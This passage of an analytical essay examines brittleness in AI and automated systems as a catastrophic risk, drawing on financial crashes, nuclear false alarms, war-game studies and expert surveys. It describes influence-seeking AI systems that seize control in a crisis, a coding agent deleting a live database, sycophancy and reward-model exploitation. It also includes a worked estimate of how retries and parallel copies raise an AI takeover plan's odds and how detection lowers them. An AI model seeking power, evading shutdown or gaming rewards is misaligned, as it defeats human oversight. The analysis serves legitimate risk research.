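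The valve was itself a safety device, and Perrow doubted that more of them would solve the problem, because each adds parts that can interact. Loosening the coupling is often more useful. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely ruins another, because departments don't depend on each other from minute to minute.

Machine learning can increase both complexity and coupling. Operators can't find out why a network did something by reading its weights, and automated systems may react to each other faster than people can follow. But a system that detects a failing pump early gives operators more time. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and his critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have had few disasters despite their complexity and tight coupling.

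In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim applies similar reasoning to civilisation. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and each fails independently with probability *F*, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*)ᴺ. With 100 components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours, whereas a modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, which can fail for many farms at once. Manheim suggests that if technology keeps developing in this way, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

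Manheim lists several assumptions that must hold for the hypothesis to be true. One is that new technology continues to trade resilience for efficiency in at least one critical area, and another is that weaknesses remain hard to find in advance. He also discusses computer networks as an apparent counterexample. Individual computers break often, but the networks keep working because engineers designed them to tolerate broken parts. He replies that such designs protect only against the faults that engineers expected. That is a fair reply, but the example still shows that a system can grow more complex without becoming more fragile if people are willing to pay for spare capacity.

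### Three crashes and outages

Finance and software provide some of the best-documented cases of failures that spread quickly. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. Official investigators traced the crash largely to an investment company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and began rapidly reselling them to each other. This increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to selling 4,500.

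At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent down on the day, and some shares traded for a cent. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about a quarter of an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The selling program followed a fixed rule, not one learned from data. EFF, an American digital-rights group, also attributes part of the crash to a single trader placing orders by hand, in a 2018 white paper on military AI.

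Another failure that involved no machine learning nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. On that server, the new instructions activated an old function that the firm had stopped using years before. In an automaton-like failure, the function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had gone through. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it later merged with a competitor.

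On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update expected 21 pieces of data but the existing software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and couldn't receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. About ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but an ordinary programming error caused the crashes.

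None of the three failures came close to a global catastrophe. In each case, people could stop the faulty program and use working equipment and accurate records to undo much of the damage. Future failures could be worse. The CrowdStrike outage left the electricity supply and most communications intact, and repairs would have taken much longer if the same fault had disabled those too. But the cases suggest that a failure becomes a catastrophe only if it destroys the means of recovery or does irreversible harm before anyone can stop it.

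### Nuclear false alarms

EFF draws the same distinction. Financial and communications systems can generally recover from cascading failures, but systems that select targets or respond automatically to incoming missiles may not. Weapons are therefore the strongest candidate for premise 3. A single mistaken launch could kill millions, and nobody could reverse it.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live warning system. Fighter planes took off and missile crews went on alert, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused American warning screens to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no missiles.

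The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites signaled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of missile engines. It is unclear how close this came to causing a war, since Petrov's superiors would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack.

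None of these systems used machine learning. The 1983 failure still resembles distribution shift, because the satellites encountered an alignment of sun and cloud that their designers had not prepared for. People caught all three errors with a check that worked differently from the system that had failed. A faulty chip in a display doesn't affect a radar, and Petrov's reasoning about strategy didn't depend on the satellites.

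Machine learning could weaken this protection if one model combined the evidence from all the sensors, or if similar models both produced and reviewed the warnings. Even a very low error rate might then be too high. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that in 18 months the American system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation, or about 100 a year. If an automated evaluator wrongly confirmed one such alarm in 10,000, the chance of at least one false confirmation would be about 1 per cent a year and nearly 40 per cent over 50 years. That error rate is hypothetical, and a false confirmation would not necessarily lead to a launch.

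In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both countries honour the agreement, it rules out the simplest route to disaster, in which an AI system makes that decision itself. But either country could still use AI to produce the warnings and advice a leader would rely on.

### The Patriot shootdowns

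Requiring a person to approve each decision does not always provide much protection. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, it classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar in response. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

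The Patriot relied on rules that engineers had written, so these were not failures of machine learning. But the crews faced much the same problem as operators of a learned system would. They saw a confident label, had little other information and had to act quickly. An American defence advisory panel noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. These flights created millions of opportunities for error, so even a very unlikely mistake could be expected to happen.

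The damage was limited to three deaths partly because the aircraft belonged to allies. A similar mistake between rival powers could provoke retaliation. EFF considers the interaction between opposing countries' automated systems the greatest danger of military AI, because each system would react to the other in ways that neither side had tested. The trading programs in the Flash Crash interacted in a similar way, but an exchange could interrupt them by halting all trading for five seconds, and no authority can do that to two armies.

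### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave in command of simulated countries. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and some did so even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare but occurred most often with a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

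In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one intended for the battlefield. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. All-out nuclear war was much less common.

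Payne found that GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This bears directly on brittleness, because an official who had seen only the open-ended games would have misjudged the model. The model's aggression may have been reasonable within the game, however, because a player loses nothing by escalating on the last turn if nothing happens afterwards.

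That is one of several reasons to doubt that the simulations predict real decisions. A model may recognise that it is in a game, and its training data include many stories and strategy texts in which crises escalate. The researchers also gave the models sole command, whereas a government would be more likely to ask them for advice. It is hard to say whether the models are unusually aggressive unless people play the same game. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a different game, about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but differed considerably in some of the individual actions they chose. In any case, a model that escalates as a strategy for winning is not malfunctioning, so most of these results are weak evidence about brittleness.

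Reliability has nevertheless become an issue in actual military contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which it opposed on civil liberties grounds, and fully autonomous weapons. Its objection to the weapons was partly about brittleness. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, though he did not rule out such weapons in principle. The dispute shows that a major customer wanted to keep this option open, which gives premise 3 some support, although the Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in this way.

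### Scenarios of wider collapse

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how a failure could spread through a whole society. He imagined a future in which automated systems run much of the economy, law enforcement and the armed forces. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few of these systems go wrong. The disruption exposes other systems to conditions further from their training data, and they begin to fail too. Frightened people make matters worse. Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure" and thought society might eventually become too dependent on automation to recover from one.

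Christiano's scenario involves more than brittleness, because he assumed that some of the systems seek influence. Training would have produced systems that behave well because good behaviour earns them more power. In a severe enough crisis, they could gain more by seizing control, so they would stop cooperating. In Christiano's view, this differs from an ordinary accident because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

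Without that assumption, the first half of the scenario could still happen, but the outcome is less likely to be permanent, because broken systems wouldn't resist people's efforts to recover. The scenario is also vague about which systems would fail and why people couldn't repair them. Even with the assumption, influential systems might not benefit from a collapse, since they would have the most to lose.

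Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives accidents a smaller role. He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that together they could amount to an existential catastrophe. The harms include accidents, cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Bales observes that AI could increase the total damage from accidents even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do, because one mistake in a system that connects many others may do much more damage.

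The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Frequent blackouts or hospital shutdowns, for example, would use up money and attention that governments need for other problems, while disinformation would make it harder to agree on what to do. Bales describes three ways this could end in existential catastrophe: a small group gains lasting power, people gradually lose control of a society that AI systems run, or AI systems seize power. An accident would not be the final cause in any of them. He presents the model as plausible enough to investigate, not as a forecast, and notes that a dramatic accident could reduce other harms by prompting careful regulation.

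Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes the disaster more or less directly. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society over many years, until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, by which time manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment have left people distrustful and economies unstable. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. AI systems in healthcare and communications, whose errors had been minor in normal times, start to fail badly in the new conditions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this scenario, a deliberate attack starts the disaster and brittleness makes it worse.

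Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can quickly become global, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a year or two.

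## How experts and official bodies rate the risk

Neither scenarios like Kasirzadeh's nor accident records show how likely a catastrophe is, so researchers have asked experts for estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks, including "lack of capability or robustness", which is close to brittleness, and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is close to misalignment.

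### How the survey worked

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can change their own. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with prominent colleagues, and repeating the questions helps clear up disagreements caused by misreading them. This study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. They finished before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

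Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk to qualify. They came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Some had nominated themselves. Only 20 per cent of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 127 rated robustness and 125 rated misalignment.

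For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
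| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments take cost-effective steps.

A risk's mean severity is the average of the severity levels, weighted by the points given to each. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page from the research group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, which averages 2.55. A risk with 45 points on minor harm and 55 on substantial has the same average, although it has no points on catastrophic harm. The probability of catastrophic harm is therefore more relevant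 here than the mean.

### The ratings for robustness and misalignment

Under business as usual, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest probability of catastrophe, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent. They put misalignment at about 17 per cent, or 9 per cent with mitigations.

The results imply that, with mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from lack of capability or robustness was between 5 and 10 per cent, because all 24 risks were above 5 per cent and this one was not among the five above 10 per cent. That is at most about 4 points below the probability for misalignment, and possibly slightly above it. A gap of 4 points would be small for a survey of this size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for competition between AI developers, for example, ran from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent under business as usual.

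Neither risk was among the five with the highest mean severity, so each had a mean rating of at most 3.44, below the midpoint between substantial and severe harm. Neither was among the five that experts most often named as a top concern.

The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among the risks with more disagreement, because there is no historical record to anchor the estimates. Some experts thought that current AI has no goals of its own. Another expected that by 2030 models would manage engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned agent to sustain a cyberattack on infrastructure. Commenting on robustness, one expert thought catastrophe possible by a different route, if "fragile AI components underpin critical national infrastructure or defense systems without fallback mechanisms". This view is close to premises 3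 and 4 of the brittleness argument, and it implies that the danger depends more on where people install a system than on how capable the system is.

There are good reasons to distrust the absolute numbers. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because one event could count under several risks and they never asked for a combined estimate. But if 85 per cent is implausible, then the risks must overlap heavily or the individual estimates must be too high.

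Experts on a danger also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, although some of the difference arises because some estimates used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. Neither group has a track record on AI catastrophes, though general forecasters may have good records on elections or wars. The comparison between risks is somewhat more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, because a general tendency to exaggerate would raise both ratings. The comparison could still overstate one risk if the people who study it are unusually worried about it.

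### What the experts were counting

A loss of $100 billion counted as a "catastrophe", the top level in this survey, even if nobody died, so the term includes events that are not global catastrophes. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost America's largest companies about $5.4 billion, so an outage twenty times as expensive would reach the top level.

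The loss didn't have to come from a single event, either. According to MIT FutureTech, the question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over the five years, and some experts evidently added up many small harms. One wrote that it would be hard to keep the damage from biased AI below $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years without any single disaster. An expert who reasoned the same way about robustness could have assigned points to catastrophe because of millions of small errors in software, medicine and finance. Those losses would be a serious problem, but they aren't the kind of harm the brittleness argument is about.

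The categories also overlap. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that always perform badly as well as those that fail when conditions change. The study's definition of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm from a "failure in the AI system", and its definition of multi-agent risks includes cascading failures, so a blackout set off by a brittle agent could belong in any of the three categories.

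The experts drew the line between robustness and misalignment in different places. One classed a coding agent's deletion of part of a live database as a conflict between AI and human goals, since the agent was presumably completing a step in its plan. Another put jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, under "brittle behavior", although many researchers treat sycophancy as a product of training on the wrong objective. Reclassifying such cases could easily change the two categories' ratings by more than the few points that separate them. The study is therefore decent evidence that many experts take catastrophic malfunctions seriously, but it can't show whether brittleness or misalignment is the greater danger.

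### How major documents classify unreliability

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from an American research centre, makes the most direct case for catastrophic risk. It divides accidents into failures of robustness, in which unusual inputs make a system malfunction; failures of specification, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what people wanted; and failures of assurance, in which people can't adequately monitor or control the system.

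They illustrate these with invented scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. In one, an American missile defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and automatically fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. This resembles the Soviet false alarm of 1983, except that the system acts before anyone in Petrov's position can judge the warning. In another scenario, a windstorm damages the sensors at a chemical plant, the control system still reads "safe", and chlorine drifts towards a city through vents that staff have left open.

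In two scenarios, the same equipment fails for different reasons. An electricity company uses software to decide when its power stations should run. An engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The data indicate a huge oversupply of power, so the software shuts down several stations and blacks out the region. A year later, an improved version discards bad data, but this does not prevent a second blackout. The software's objective rewards profit and ignores wear, so it runs the turbines too hard during a heat wave and dozens break. To be a distinct risk, brittleness must cause failures without a wrong objective, and only the first blackout meets that condition.

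On premise 2, Arnold and Toner also point out that organisations may keep using old systems even if future ones are more robust. Banks and government agencies still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and a fragile model from 2020 could likewise stay in use for decades. The brief's scenarios show only that such events are conceivable, because a writer can make every safeguard fail at the right moment. The brief gives no estimate of how often that would happen.

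*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) sorts catastrophes into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, with no separate category for unreliability. Hendrycks and his colleagues place accidents under organisational risks, where they draw on Perrow's theory and blame weak safety cultures as much as the technology. In one of their examples, a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward, so a model meant to write pleasant text learned overnight to write offensive text. The rogue AI category includes their discussion of how robust the proxies used in training are. They accept that accidents could be catastrophic, but in their scheme the remedy for most accidents is better management.

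The MIT AI Risk Repository draws on 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and supplied the 24 categories for the Delphi study. The repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists lack of capability or robustness separately from misalignment, within a broader group for safety, failures and limitations. The definition of this risk refers to "significant consequences", especially in critical applications, but doesn't specify their size. The separate entry shows that researchers often name this risk, but it doesn't show that they consider it catastrophic.

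The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led with the support of some 30 governments, also separates reliability from loss of control, with a section on each under malfunctions. It lists invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice as typical reliability failures, and warns that people have less opportunity to intervene before an AI agent's mistake does harm. It associates the most extreme outcomes, including human extinction, with loss of control. Three of these four documents give unreliability its own category, but only Arnold and Toner trace how a robustness failure could lead to war.

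### What safety frameworks set limits on

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged a lack of capability or robustness as a risk in their public documents, compared with 2 per cent for misalignment. There was no clear relation between how often companies acknowledged a risk and how severe the Delphi experts judged it to be. Unreliable software is a familiar business problem, so a company that mentions it may be thinking of lawsuits or lost customers rather than mass deaths.

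The leading AI developers have the opposite emphasis in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers require stronger protection. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set no threshold for unreliability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, as well as models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and the company kept both when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

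Brittleness appears in these frameworks as a weakness in safeguards. If a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer must show that the model's refusals and filters withstand attempts to get around them. This requirement addresses misuse but wouldn't catch an accidental failure in a model that controls a power station.

The thresholds concern what a model can do, so errors make a model look safer. A model that makes too many mistakes to complete a cyberattack stays below the threshold, yet the same mistakes could be dangerous if it ran a chemical plant. A developer would also struggle to set one limit on unreliability, since an error rate that is harmless in a writing assistant could be disastrous in missile defence. The lack of a threshold for unreliability is therefore weak evidence that developers think it can't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, thousands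 of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, doesn't depend on whether the cause is an attack or an accident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes slightly further. It requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, and the code lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible causes. Signatories therefore have to consider unreliability, but the code sets no limit on it.

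The EU's AI Act deals with robustness more directly in its rules for high-risk uses, which have yet to take effect. These rules require AI safety components in electricity and water supply, for example, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and they mention backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The requirement applies to the use, where the stakes are known, instead of to the model. But the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it leaves out missile warning and weapons, where a single failure could do the most harm.

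## Whether brittleness is a separate risk or part of others

Whether brittleness is a separate risk depends on what unreliable systems can do, where people use them and what would make them reliable. Unreliability arguably even makes one kind of catastrophe less likely.

### Unreliability as a protection

An AI system that tried to take control from people would probably have to carry out a long plan in circumstances its training didn't cover. A system that fails unpredictably would be bad at this. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) makes a related point about "weak pseudo-agents", systems that push towards an outcome without pursuing it consistently. Her example is a house-tidying robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could do the job well, but we shouldn't expect it to invent strange new ways of making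 the house tidy, or to pursue tidiness reliably in an unfamiliar setting.

Suppose a takeover requires 1,000 steps, and the system has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the plan at each one. Its chance of completing them all is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000. But the same error rate makes an accident almost certain if a single mistake is enough to cause one.

Retrying can also remove much of the protection. If the system noticed each mistake and could retry the failed step once, it would fail at only one step in 10,000 and complete the plan about 90 per cent of the time. This assumes that the first failure does no lasting damage and that the second attempt fails independently, so retrying wouldn't help with systematic errors.

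Many copies could also each attempt the whole plan. With 23,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. But if people notice one failed attempt in 100 and then shut down every copy, the chance that a copy succeeds first is only about 0.4 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that repeated attempts help. Gleave (2023) mentions in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a Go player on his team adapted the ring strategy to another program, Leela Zero, after only a few games of trial and error. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help the rest.

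Unreliability therefore protects against plans that need a long run of successes and that people can interrupt after a failure. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' forecast of industrial accidents rather than takeovers, but unreliability doesn't limit how large the accidents could be. The protection is also unlikely to last, because developers are trying, for commercial reasons, to make their agents reliable.

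### Confinement by ordinary engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) challenge premise 3 of the brittleness argument. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

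Some argue that a system has to perform well on less important tasks before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game harms nobody.

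Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary safety engineering to contain many of the remaining failures. This includes fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state; circuit breakers, which stop it when some measurement crosses a limit; and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. They are skeptical of having a person approve every decision, because the person tends to approve decisions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

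They think companies usually suffer for their carelessness. Cruise, which put its driverless cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a company doesn't always bear the full cost of its mistakes. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets can save $1 million a year by letting an AI system run a chemical plant, but this creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs other people $10 billion. The expected harm to others is $10 million a year. The company can't lose more than its $50 million, so its expected loss is $50,000 a year, which is less than the $1 million it saves.

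Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem and say that regulation can make companies pay. But Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues observe in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that strong safety rules almost always come only after a disaster. Their example is the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed with unsafe shortcuts to keep up with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite aviation as an industry that holds AI to its existing safety standards, but the crashes show that strict standards don't always withstand competition.

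A good record on routine cases can also lead people to trust a system too early. If a system handles 20 cases a day for two years, or 14,600 cases, without a serious error, its operators may reasonably stop checking every answer. By the formula for random testing, this record suggests a serious error rate below about one in 5,000, but only for cases like the ones the system has handled. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who can't tell when to override a model may defer to it too much.

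Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis model to explain why people adopt complex models slowly in dangerous settings. They trace the model's failure to a hidden flaw in its data. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on a sign that someone already suspected an infection. The example is awkward for their argument because hospitals did adopt the model, and its poor performance was discovered only afterwards.

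There is little evidence on how quickly AI is being adopted. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, writes that AI has since moved quickly from experiments into systems that process payments, assist clinical decisions and manage infrastructure, though this is one practitioner's impression, not a count. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, lists a race to adopt AI across the economy as one form of national competition, and warns that damaging incidents may become persistent.

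Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for exceptions. They say an agent that controlled nearly every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, although they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. They exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves a large gap because weapons and missile-warning systems are the strongest candidates for premise 3.

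Critics have mostly attacked the essay's wider outlook. Prospect (2025) objected that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, but people's reasons for liking the essay have no bearing on how fast power companies are adopting AI.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later exchange with the writer Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan made clear that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They accepted that hospitals, power grids and others often have weak defences and face real danger. They would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, than restrict which models companies can release. Thompson worried about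 new dangers from AI, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the exchange did little to settle how soon people will rely on AI in dangerous settings.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that people can hold contradictory worldviews that each seem almost true by definition to those who hold them. The disagreement about brittleness is easier to investigate than a conflict between such worldviews, because researchers could count the power grids, hospitals and chemical plants where an AI system can take a dangerous action, and check how many have a fallback that works without it.

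### Whether greater ability cures brittleness

Gleave considers the hopeful view that machine-learning systems are easy to fool mainly because they are still incompetent. KataGo is superhuman at Go but struggles with positions that require careful counting. If such weaknesses are signs that today's systems only imitate intelligence, truly intelligent systems might not have them.

Several of the earlier findings support this view:

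- The leading closed models mostly kept their accuracy when researchers reformatted mathematics problems.
- Prompt-injection success rates fell sharply in 2026, and the length of task that agents can complete grew quickly.
- In Graham and colleagues' reanalysis, larger models gave steadier answers.
- Bubeck and Sellke's law describes an obstacle that larger networks can overcome.

Other findings count against it:

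- KataGo lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat.
- In Howe and colleagues' tests, larger models were not reliably harder to fool without special training.
- GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to fool in OpenAI's own test than two less capable models.
- Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

Some of the improvement in 2026 came from added safeguards and training against attacks, not from general ability, so robustness seems to depend at least partly on separate work by developers. Gleave calls this added burden a "robustness tax". DensePure, a method for making image classifiers provably resistant to small changes, led its field in 2022 but labelled only 84 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, a level unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier. A developer with a more capable system could accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for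 robustness, but a competitor might choose to keep the accuracy.

In 2023 Gleave estimated a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45 per cent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. He counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit these systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a fairly low standard. The estimates are subjective, concern deliberate attacks, and predate the recent improvements.

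The history of codes gives some support to the idea that brittleness might be solved late. Code-makers and code-breakers were evenly matched for decades. One standard cipher appeared in 1975 and was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, still seems secure. However, Gleave points out that people are intelligent and still fall for extreme manipulation, as with cult members who have lost their possessions, their freedom and even their lives.

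Even if systems stop being brittle on any fixed task as they become more capable, people will probably give them harder tasks and more of them. If the failure rate falls to a tenth but people use the systems a hundred times as much, there will be ten times as many failures. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether reliability improves faster than people's willingness to rely on the systems, and tests of models alone can't measure that.

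### Brittle safeguards and reward models

Gleave is less worried about a brittle system acting in the world than about brittleness in the helper systems that developers use to train or check the main system. If a helper is brittle, the main system can end up with bad aims that nobody detects. On this view, brittleness matters mainly because it makes misalignment worse.

The clearest example is a reward model, the kind of learned scorer that developers use in training. Suppose an answer's true quality ranges from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 10,000, to which it adds 20 points. On random answers its average error is only 0.002 points, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test. But developers use it to find the highest-scoring answers, and any overrated answer beats every correctly scored one:

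| Number of answers compared | Chance that the winner is overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

Searching for high scores therefore makes an otherwise rare error nearly certain. Training has a similar effect, because once the model happens to produce an overrated answer, training makes similar answers more likely. This can happen even if the model has no information that the scores are wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making reward models resistant to adversarial inputs and testing them regularly for loopholes.

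Gleave notes that reward models for language often give high scores to gibberish. Human judges can correct some of these errors, but they make mistakes of their own. In one experiment he mentions, a simulated robot learned to look as if it were grasping an object without doing so.

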